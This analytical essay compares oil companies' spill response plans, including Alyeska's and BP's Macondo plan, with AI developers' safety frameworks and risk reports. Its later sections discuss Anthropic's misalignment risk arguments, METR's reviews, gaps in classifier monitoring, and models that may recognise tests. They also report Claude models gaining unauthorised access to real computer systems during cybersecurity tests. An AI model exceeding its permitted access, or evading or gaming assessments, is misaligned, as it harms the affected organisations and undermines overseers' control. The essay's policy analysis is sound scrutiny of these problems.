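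In August 2026 the department proposed loosening the Arctic drilling rules. Capping stacks have a better record than in 2010, which is a reasonable argument for relying on them more but a weaker one for doing without a nearby relief rig. A stack is of little use if the wellhead is too damaged to hold it or the well is too weak to close. Pemex and BP both eventually needed relief wells, and both were working in warm water.

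## Why companies file plans they cannot carry out

Oil companies filed spill plans they could not carry out long before they drilled in a mile of water, and regulators approved those plans too. The sociologist Lee Clarke called them fantasy documents in *Mission Improbable* (1999), and journalists applied the term to BP within weeks of the Macondo blowout. Clarke's theory explains BP's skimming figure fairly well, but it is much less convincing as an explanation of why BP had no way to close the well.

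### Clarke's fantasy documents

Clarke was studying plans for nuclear war when the Exxon Valdez ran aground in 1989, and he went to Alaska to see how organisations had responded. In the public library at Valdez, he found that the town had a plan for a nuclear attack but none for a large oil spill. In *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf* (2010), Clarke recalled telling a former oil industry employee in an Anchorage bar that the plans "read like fantasy documents." More formally, he called them symbolic plans.

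Planners base a working plan on what worked when someone dealt with the event or something close to it. When they write a fantasy document, they have no such experience and fill the gap with assumptions. The organisation then presents the result as a promise it can keep. The document's main use is to persuade other people that experts have the danger under control.

This is not quite lying, because a liar knows the truth, and in some of Clarke's cases nobody knew enough to say what would work. He thought that companies and officials might well believe their own plans, though not all of them did. After Clarke gave a talk to regulators and industry staff, a man approached him at the taxi stand and quietly agreed with him, but added that "we kind of have to pretend" otherwise, according to an interview in Grist (2010).

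One of Clarke's cases is the US Postal Service's plan for delivering mail after a nuclear war. Guillén (2001), reviewing the book in *Administrative Science Quarterly*, writes that the plan set out lines of command, replacements for dead staff and the available transport. Members of Congress asked who would be left to write letters or pay bills. Another case is the evacuation of Long Island after a nuclear accident. Electricity companies knew a good deal about storms, so they based their plans for a reactor accident on plans for natural disasters. Clarke calls such a claimed resemblance an affinity. It lets planners treat a danger they cannot estimate as a larger version of one they already manage.

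Guillén thought Clarke was right not to present these plans simply as the work of scheming executives. Regulators, courts, consultants, protest groups and the media all push companies to produce a plan, and the resulting document is partly a compromise among their demands.

### The plan for Prince William Sound

The oil spill case comes from Clarke's field study, *Organizational Foresight and the Exxon Oil Spill*. He spent ten days in Alaska in July 1989 and interviewed about 20 people. He focused on the spill plan of Alyeska, the consortium of seven oil companies, including BP, that ran the Alaska pipeline and its tanker terminal. The plan had 248 pages, perhaps two-thirds of them maps and equipment lists. It included a scenario for a spill of 4,000 barrels and, because state regulators insisted, a two-page scenario for one of 200,000 barrels, which was still smaller than the roughly 260,000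 barrels the Exxon Valdez lost.

| What Alyeska expected to happen to the oil | 4,000-barrel spill | 200,000-barrel spill |
|---|---|---|
| Crews recover it at sea | 25% | 50% |
| Crews recover it from the shore | 37.5% | 15% |
| It disperses | 25% | 15% |
| It evaporates or weathers | 10% | 15% |
| It stays in the environment | 2.5% | 5% |

Alyeska planned for two spills, one 50 times the size of the other, yet it expected to recover 65 percent of the oil from the larger spill and 62.5 percent from the smaller. It assumed flawless communications, the same calm seas and good visibility for both spills, and a lighter wind for the larger one.

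When the Exxon Valdez ran aground, the only barge that could carry boom to it had been unloaded for replacement, which caused a ten-hour delay. Alaska had 4,000 gallons of dispersant, but an effective response would have needed nearly 500,000. By the third day the wind was blowing at 70 miles an hour.

### The argument and its weak points

Clarke argues that society demands a plan before it allows a dangerous activity, even though nobody has experience of controlling the worst accident. Planners therefore scale up from small accidents they can manage, and the resulting plan reassures people but does not guide those who have to respond to an accident.

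Alyeska had to file a plan before the pipeline opened in 1977, according to the National Wildlife Federation's *Tragedy in Alaska*, and the Oil Pollution Act later required the same of offshore operators. But the law asked companies to respond only as far as was practicable, so BP could have filed a realistic plan saying it expected to recover very little.

Clarke's reply is political. He told Grist that no effective response to a large spill on the open sea exists, and that anyone who admitted this would give opponents an opportunity. Rex Tillerson of ExxonMobil did admit something close to this in June 2010, but he was answering hostile questions in Congress after the accident, not applying for a permit. MMS had also written on its website that crews recover 10 to 15 percent of spilled oil at best. People in both industry and government could therefore admit the limits of clean-up in public,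 but they left those limits out of the plans that companies needed for permission to drill. This supports Clarke's view that the need for permission made candour difficult.

The claim about experience is more doubtful. It is true of delivering mail after a nuclear war, but oil spills are frequent. Clarke wrote in 1989 that the world could expect at least one spill of more than 7.5 million gallons every year, and in 2010 he noted that experts could have studied Ixtoc. Michelle West (2019), in the *Georgetown Environmental Law Review*, argues that BP failed to plan for known problems with blowout preventers, and that Taylor Energy, whose Gulf spill began in 2004, failed to plan for likely weather.

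Clarke can answer that companies had seen large spills but had never controlled one. He defined success as recovering 20 percent of the oil, said nobody had done so on open water, and predicted that BP would not either. He was right about oil on the water, since skimming and burning removed about 8 percent at Macondo. But BP captured another 17 percent at the well, which his prediction did not cover. Engineers also closed the well within three months, using a capping stack they had assembled during the spill. Companies could have built one years earlier, and Clarke's theory that they pretend to control the uncontrollable does not explain why they didn't.

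Alyeska's arithmetic clearly shows scaling up. For the Gulf, Clarke acknowledged in 2010 that he was guessing. He thought it highly likely that BP had assumed its shallow-water methods would work in deep water. BP's early attempts to adapt shallow-water equipment support this guess, as do its plan's nearly identical paragraphs on a pipeline leak and a blowout. Clarke went too far in suspecting that the companies "never modeled anything close to a worst case." BP's daily discharge figures were well above what Macondo released, but its planned response was for a small spill.

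Much of a plan for a small spill does scale to a larger one, since a company can hire more boats or open a second command post. A planner could also argue that all planning extrapolates. But oil recovery does not scale in the same way, because a skimmer collects only the oil it meets. The repeated paragraphs do not establish that planners thought of a blowout as a large leak, because a contractor in a hurry would have produced the same text.

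The hardest question for Clarke is whom the Gulf plans reassured. The public could not read them, and MMS showed only a few to outside experts. Spiked's *Why BP is not very slick in an emergency* (2010) borrowed the term "fantasy document" but concluded that the companies expected no one to read or check their plans, which would make the text an odd way to persuade anyone.

Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2022), in *Writing plans instead of eliminating risks*, call a document an "enabling device" when it allows work to start, for example by satisfying a contract. People may then believe that someone has dealt with the risk, and start managing the document instead of the danger. On this account, approval can reassure people who never open the plan. BP relied on approval in this way in its Macondo filing, certifying that it could handle a spill there because MMS had already approved the regional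 plan.

Guillén mainly criticises Clarke for wavering over whether fantasy documents do any harm. At some points the organisations in the book seem to carry on exactly as before, but towards the end Clarke argues that such plans make organisations less vigilant and less likely to learn. Guillén suspects that the later view is correct but wanted better support for it. The Gulf case provides some support. BP cited its ability to respond when it predicted no significant harm to beaches and wildlife refuges, so the inflated capacity became part of the case for drilling. Nothing in the Gulf record establishes that the plan also made anyone on the rig less careful.

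*Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents* (Birkland, 2009) extends the idea of fantasy documents to reports written after a disaster, which often serve to prove that someone in authority has "done something." The follow-up to the 2002 spill exercise in New Orleans partly fits, since the Coast Guard had no formal process for consulting old lessons when the real spill came. But the exercise report itself was specific and mostly right, so the problem was that its readers failed to act on it, not that it was a fantasy document.

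### Cheap compliance

*Environmental Crisis and the Paradox of Organizing* (Macey 2011) lists the usual explanations for industrial accidents: managers put money before safety, enforcement was weak, or the industry had captured its regulator. Macey objects that these explanations neglect how organisations behave during the response. But companies wrote their plans before any response began, so the same explanations are still serious rivals to Clarke's account of the plans.

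The Gulf plans look very much like what companies would file if they only wanted to satisfy a checklist at low cost. Such companies would borrow text, leave posts unfilled and take trouble only where someone was likely to check or where their own interests were at stake. The Response Group, which supplied plans to five of the world's largest oil companies, had about 35 employees, according to the Portland Press Herald. BP used one model for all its Gulf wells, based on a location about 33 miles from the accident.

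Verchick (2015), in *Remember the Gulf Walrus! One Big Lesson from the BP Oil Spill*, calls BP's plan "sloppy homework" and says the company copied it from a plan for Arctic drilling. The wildlife table lists manatees as well as walruses, so a national checklist is a more likely source, but the plan was still sloppy. The walruses are better evidence for low-effort compliance than for Clarke's theory, because a company trying hard to persuade a reader would have removed them.

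Clarke considered a version of this explanation for Alaska, where critics blamed greed. He agreed that profit mattered but did not think it was a full explanation, because the state had approved Alyeska's plan and the Coast Guard had cut back its own monitoring of tankers. The same objection applies in the Gulf, where saving money explains why a company would file a poor plan but not why MMS accepted it.

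### A regulator too close to the industry

Regulatory capture could explain the approval. *Captured by Disaster* (Carrigan, 2014) cites a definition of capture as regulation applied for the benefit of the regulated companies instead of the public. *Conflict of Interest That Led to the Gulf Oil Disaster* (Honigsberg, 2011) traces the problem to 1982, when Interior Secretary James Watt put revenue collection and oversight in one agency, MMS. Honigsberg accuses MMS of granting hundreds of exemptions and letting companies draft rules that suited them.

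Carrigan disagrees. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011), he argued that the notorious misconduct at MMS happened largely in the separate revenue unit, and that if revenue had been corrupting regulation, congressional oversight would probably have revealed it. The second argument is weak because Carrigan himself says that Congress concentrated on revenue and paid little critical attention to regulation, so it could easily have missed the problem.

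*Why Agencies Fail*, a post on a Middlebury College politics blog, argues instead that MMS was doing what members of Congress from the Gulf expected when it sped up permits. An agency that follows elected politicians is not captured in the usual sense, although the industry may have influenced the politicians.

The Coast Guard and the Environmental Protection Agency, which did not collect oil revenue, used the same formula for skimming capacity as MMS, and BSEE kept it after the department moved revenue collection elsewhere. The conflict of interest over revenue therefore cannot be the main reason BP could claim such a high capacity. Regulatory capture is more plausible as an explanation for the exemption from blowout scenarios, which spared operators work and which MMS would not explain on the record.

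### Overconfidence after quiet years

Perhaps the people who wrote and approved the plans sincerely thought a disaster would not happen. If so, they would have neglected preparations and written as confidently in private as in public. Clarke found such confidence in Alaska, where the terminal had operated for 12 years without a catastrophic spill. When Coast Guard Vice-Admiral Clyde Robbins heard about the grounding, he said, "That's impossible," and added that "we have the perfect system." Alyeska had once employed a team solely to prepare for and respond to spills, but in the early 1980s it gave the team other main duties. Clarke uses the term "disqualification heuristic" for the underlying habit of discounting evidence that a system is dangerous and giving full weight to evidence that it is safe.

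Offshore drilling shows signs of the same habit. The US Coast Guard reported that public and private investment in spill preparedness had fallen over the decade before Macondo. The Portland Press Herald reported that Shell analysed only a 48-barrel diesel spill in its exploration plans for Alaska, reasoning that a larger crude oil spill was unlikely in shallow water, and that MMS accepted this. However, the Ixtoc blowout had caused a large crude oil spill in shallow water.

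Some of the papers expressed serious doubts. Oil Change International's *Of particular concern is the ability to stop a blowout* quotes an environmental assessment from 2000 that helped open the way to deepwater drilling. The assessment raised concerns about whether a deepwater spill could be stopped once it began, and said that a seabed blowout might continue for up to 120 days, four times as long as the rules required operators to plan for.

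Many people probably trusted that a well would not blow out, and overconfidence is a good explanation for that belief. It is a poor explanation for the skimming figures, because it is much harder to believe that specialists trusted them when MMS stated on its own website how little oil crews usually recover.

### A duty no larger than the equipment

The law may have encouraged weak plans because it required operators to do only what was practicable. A company with no device for closing a deepwater well could argue that it was not required to close one quickly, and building the device would have given regulators a reason to expect more.

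If this explains the plans, companies should have prepared only for what the rules measured and done more when the rules changed. They broadly did. They had plenty of pumps, which counted under the rules, but no capping stack ready for deep water, which the rules did not require. Once regulators demanded containment equipment, operators arranged access to it within months. This timing does not clearly show that the demand caused the change, because four companies had already announced their containment system while the government was holding up deepwater drilling and Congress was watching the industry.

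The loose legal standard does not explain why companies promised so much in their plans. BP could have met it while promising very little, but PEER quotes the company's assurance that it would deploy equipment "in sufficient quantities and recovery capacity to respond effectively," even to the worst case. Clarke's point about permission fits these promises better, since a modest plan would have invited questions about whether the well should go ahead.

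### What the plans were good for

The best defence of these plans is that they prepare companies for spills in general, rather than for the worst case. A company that has just spilled oil needs signed contracts, working telephone numbers and an agreed chain of command. Clarke accepted that coordinating agencies was one of the main functions of the Alaskan plans, and he thought parts of them were fine examples of preparation. The response system built under the Oil Pollution Act has dealt with about 1,500 spills a year. Even at Macondo it helped assemble a workforce that RSIS (2010), the Singapore school of international studies, put at almost 45,000 people by early July.

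Binder (2010), in *Lessons From the BP Emergency Action Plan in Action*, argues that planners do not have to foresee every cause of a disaster if they can predict the damage. Water from a broken dam flows the same way whatever broke the dam. This is a good reason to plan for rare events, but it also counts against BP, because someone has to stop the flow from a deepwater well whatever caused the blowout.

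It is unclear how much BP's own plan helped coordinate the response, since many of the Coast Guard officers involved had never seen it. The contracts and the government's National Contingency Plan probably helped more. Even then, state officials were unsure of their role, and local officials complained that nobody consulted them properly (Birkland and DeYoung, 2011, *Emergency Response, Doctrinal Confusion, and Federalism in the Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill*).

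More organisation does not always help. Alyeska's plan said that crews would put boom around the salmon hatchery at Sawmill Bay within six hours of a 4,000-barrel spill. After the Exxon Valdez grounding, no major organisation did so for several days. Fishermen from Cordova and other villages asked Exxon and then the state for help, without success, so they pooled their money and saved the bay with boom bought from as far away as Japan.

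Practice seems to matter more than the written plan. *Contingency Planning*, a legal commentary on the spill, observes that regular fire drills on the Deepwater Horizon probably saved some lives, but that BP and the government do not appear to have held a full-scale test of their plans for a worst-case discharge. Clarke says airlines plan well, partly because pilots can report dangers anonymously and without fear of reprisal. Airlines can also learn from frequent small incidents. Oil spill responders get similar experience from the 1,500 ordinary spills a year, but they have very little experience with a well that keeps flowing.

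BP could have written an honest plan by keeping the useful parts, the list of contractors and telephone numbers, and adding the recovery rate from MMS's website. For the Mississippi Canyon well, BP would then have told MMS that crews would recover at most 25,000 to 37,500 of the 250,000 barrels released each day. Clarke thought the public might well accept such a risk after an open discussion, or might make oil companies pay more in advance for taking it. MMS would have had to decide whether to approve a well knowing that most of the oil would escape in a blowout.

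## The comparison with risk plans written by AI developers

The companies that build the most capable AI models also publish plans for accidents that nobody has experience controlling. In a framework, a company lists the capabilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. It sets a threshold for each capability and promises safeguards for any model that crosses it. In a risk report, the company argues that the models it has already built are safe enough.

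Twelve companies published safety frameworks after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, lists what the frameworks share. Besides thresholds, they cover protecting a trained model from theft, preventing its misuse and the conditions under which the company would halt a release.

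### What the law requires

Companies wrote the first frameworks voluntarily, but California and the European Union have since turned parts of them into legal duties.

| Source of the duty | What a large developer has to do | Is government approval needed before release? |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own framework | What it promised, though it can revise the promise | No |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a framework and follow it, summarise its risk assessments, report serious incidents | No |
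| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce the most serious risks, report serious incidents | No, but the European Commission can demand information and restrict a model |

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, including when the developer ignores its own framework. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises criticism by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin that a draft federal bill would override significant parts of state law. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, shared the draft with Congress.

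In the EU, the safety and security chapter of the code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out one way to comply with the AI Act. A company that signs it agrees to adopt a framework and send the Commission's AI Office a report on each of its most capable models. Signing is voluntary, but the duties in the Act are mandatory, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

Oil companies needed the Minerals Management Service (MMS) to approve their response plans, but AI developers need nobody's approval for their frameworks or risk reports. The quality of an AI developer's plan therefore depends much more on the developer and on whoever it allows to check the plan.

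### Comparisons with nuclear power and banking

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) compares AI with several industries and considers nuclear power the most direct parallel. It cites research by Juraku and Sugawara on Japan before the Fukushima accident, where formal compliance procedures allowed serious safety problems to persist. The researchers describe a "strategic overlooking of 'uncomfortable knowledge'" by officials. That description also fits MMS fairly well, since the agency approved BP's skimming figure despite the information about recovery on its own website. The paper concludes that AI rules should reward companies for engaging with new risks rather than for following a set procedure.

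The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, makes a harsher comparison. Its *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* examines five companies' documents and argues that they fall below the baseline for risk assessment in mature fields. The documents date from 2023 to 2025, so the criticism predates the long risk reports of 2026. Offshore drilling was also a mature field, but its baseline was only a pump rating multiplied by 20 percent.

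Anthropic prefers a comparison with banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. It has invited METR's staff to work in its offices under a similar arrangement.

### What Anthropic claimed and what METR made of it

Anthropic published its second full risk report in August 2026. An earlier trial from October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), judged the risk from the company's models acting against human wishes to be "very low, but not fully negligible."

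Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) runs to 186 pages. Its longest argument concerns misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, and consists of eight claims. Some claims are about the models. Anthropic thought they were unlikely to be good at doing serious harm unnoticed, and that the misalignment it knew about was unlikely to do much damage. It thought severe, undetected misalignment throughout a model's behaviour was "very unlikely." Other claims are about safeguards. If a model did have such severe misalignment, Anthropic thought its safeguards were only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

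Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment "low," up from "very low" in February. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company attributed the change to recent incidents in which its models broke into other organisations' computers during tests.

METR reviewed the misalignment argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because they thought the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and to its training of the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher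 risk.

In the same way, an inspector might accept a weak spill plan because the well is too small to do much damage. The judgement can be right, but it stops applying once the company drills a bigger well. Anthropic had already built an unreleased model, Model 2, that it considered a noticeable improvement on its predecessor for many internal tasks, and its staff were using it heavily. If later models are capable enough to cause a catastrophe, Anthropic will need to show that its safeguards and training work, and METR found that part of the argument weakest.

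METR's other reviews of Anthropic followed a similar pattern. In May, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of an earlier model dangerously automating research was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. It relied on its own tests and the lack of public signs that the model could do such work. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

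METR, a critical reviewer, agreed with Anthropic's ratings three times, which is some evidence that they were right. But in May and October it agreed largely for different reasons, so its agreement is poor evidence that Anthropic's own reasoning would identify a dangerous model.

### Who writes the plan and chooses the scenario

BP's response plan carried the name of a contractor that also supplied text to BP's competitors. Anthropic's own researchers wrote its pilot report, and two colleagues reviewed it. People who work on the models are much less likely to make an error like the one in BP's plan, which listed walruses among Gulf of Mexico wildlife, but they also have a stake in the answer. The August report adds Claude's review of the misalignment argument, but Claude is Anthropic's own model, so this review is not independent.

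Outside readers still find mistakes. In its May review, METR noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no." The survey was small enough for this to matter, and METR also objected to its sample size and the framing of its questions. Anthropic was expected to revise the public version, whereas BP's plan kept its errors through several revisions.

The government fixed BP's worst case with a formula and a 30-day limit, whereas AI developers choose their own scenarios and set their own thresholds. Anthropic changed two thresholds in the August report, one for automating AI research and one for new biological and chemical weapons. According to SiliconANGLE, the company expects AI systems that improve themselves to become a concern once they have doubled the pace of progress. It judged that this had not happened, but was less confident of this than before.

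The freedom to move a threshold is convenient for a company whose models are approaching it. Calvin also objected that the third version of Anthropic's framework dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the changes were necessary for flexibility.

The skimming formula gives that defence some support, because it has stayed in force despite two decades of evidence against it. Changing it takes a federal rulemaking, and AI changes much faster than skimmers do. But a company can be free to update its measurements without being free to decide what to do when the result is bad. BP could choose its assumptions about a reservoir, but it was still bound by the rule that its listed equipment had to match the discharge.

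### Whether the safeguards have worked in practice

BP had never tried to skim anything like 491,721 barrels a day. AI developers use many of their safeguards every day, on real users and their own staff, which should give them far more evidence than BP had. In the August report, Anthropic describes tests of its internal monitoring and lists the monitoring's limitations.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous uses of a model. The discovery led the company to revise its past assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Jurkovic and colleagues also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

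The gap resembles a skimmer that is listed in the inventory but does not work. Regular use can reveal such faults only if someone checks, and here nobody did for most of a year. Everyday use also does not test the hardest case, in which a very capable model is working against its developer. Crews testing the capping stack in the Gulf similarly had no flowing well to practise on.

### What a reviewer can see and refuse

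MMS could have refused BP's plan. METR has no such power over Anthropic, but it reviews plans more critically than MMS did and publishes its findings.

For the October review, METR's staff worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or remove any passage, though it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) later announced that the company was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six employees also have company equipment and office space. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, quotes the company as giving up its veto and limiting redactions to narrow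 categories agreed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything, because some information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Outside evaluators such as METR can read the unpublished material and report their conclusions. This is a reasonable answer to the problem, and BP had no similar arrangement, but it still leaves the public dependent on METR's judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

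In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the writer SE Gyges (2026) doubts that METR can do the job at all. Gyges points out that METR has about 35 employees, that it accepts free use of AI companies' models, and that by its own account some of its staff have strong social ties to those companies' employees. Gyges also rejects the banking comparison, because a bank examiner works for the government and the bank cannot make the examiner leave.

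METR's reviews are too critical to be the work of a captured reviewer, so the charge that it lacks independence is less persuasive than the charge that it lacks authority. If METR concluded that a model was dangerous, it could tell the public, but Anthropic would decide what to do. A regulator with METR's expertise and MMS's legal power would be stronger than either. The EU's AI Office comes closest on paper, although developers do not need its approval before releasing a model.

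### What happens when a plan proves wrong

An AI developer may have to search for its own failures, whereas everyone could see that the plan had failed at Macondo. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but an outside partner had misconfigured the tests and connected them to the open internet.

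Anthropic had found the three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what its models did. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search missed a set of records. Staff discovered the omission in August while gathering transcripts for an outside review that METR had not yet written, and found a fourth incident, from January. They then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

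Anthropic also changed its explanation. Calvin noted that the company first wrote to Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of the configuration error, not of misaligned goals, a letter it later walked back. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The second account is more useful because correcting the configuration would not have changed how the models behaved once they were online.

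Congress took an interest, as it had in 2010. METR's president, Chris Painter, told a Senate hearing in September that policymakers needed reliable information about what AI systems had actually done (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). Anthropic raised its risk rating and changed its practices, whereas BP had no occasion to change its plan until the well blew out. The AI incidents were small, however. In a catastrophe that cannot be undone, a company would have no equivalent of the 87 days BP spent trying one device after another.

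### Where the comparison fails

BP's response plan was supposed to explain what the company would do after an accident, however unlikely. Anthropic devotes much of its risk report to arguing that an accident is unlikely, so the report is closer to the parts of BP's exploration plan in which the company dismissed the chance of a spill. An AI developer could write something more like a response plan by assuming that a model had escaped its control and stating who would do what, with which equipment.

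Oil is also measured in barrels, so anyone could check BP's storage against its skimming capacity by simple division. No similar calculation is possible with "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely." Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 1 percent chance of severe hidden misalignment and that safeguards would fail to contain it 20 percent of the time. The chance of a catastrophe is then 0.2 percent. If the two numbers are instead 5 percent and 40 percent, the chance is 2 percent, ten times higher. Both pairs of numbers could fit Anthropic's wording.

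Better arithmetic would not solve this, because nobody knows the right numbers for AI risk. Spill planners had evidence from Ixtoc, the Exxon Valdez and decades of smaller accidents, and they could measure how a skimmer performed in a tank. Ajeya Cotra of METR argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) says that companies' claims are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove, and that companies should publish much more evidence before outsiders talk about auditing it. On that view, MMS's failure was worse than any AI reviewer's so far, because MMS had the evidence and did not use it.

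A good test result is weaker evidence for an AI model than for a capping stack, because a model, unlike a well or its equipment, may recognise that it is being tested. MIRI points out that an AI system might actively undermine its own assessment, and Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

In its list of limitations, Anthropic says its models might be better at causing harm undetected than it thinks, and that their abilities might change suddenly as they grow. BP's plan included no such warning about its skimmers. Clarke thought the need for permission discouraged oil companies from being candid, and AI developers do not yet need permission. If governments begin to require approval, they will have to make sure a company does not lose it simply for admitting what it cannot do.
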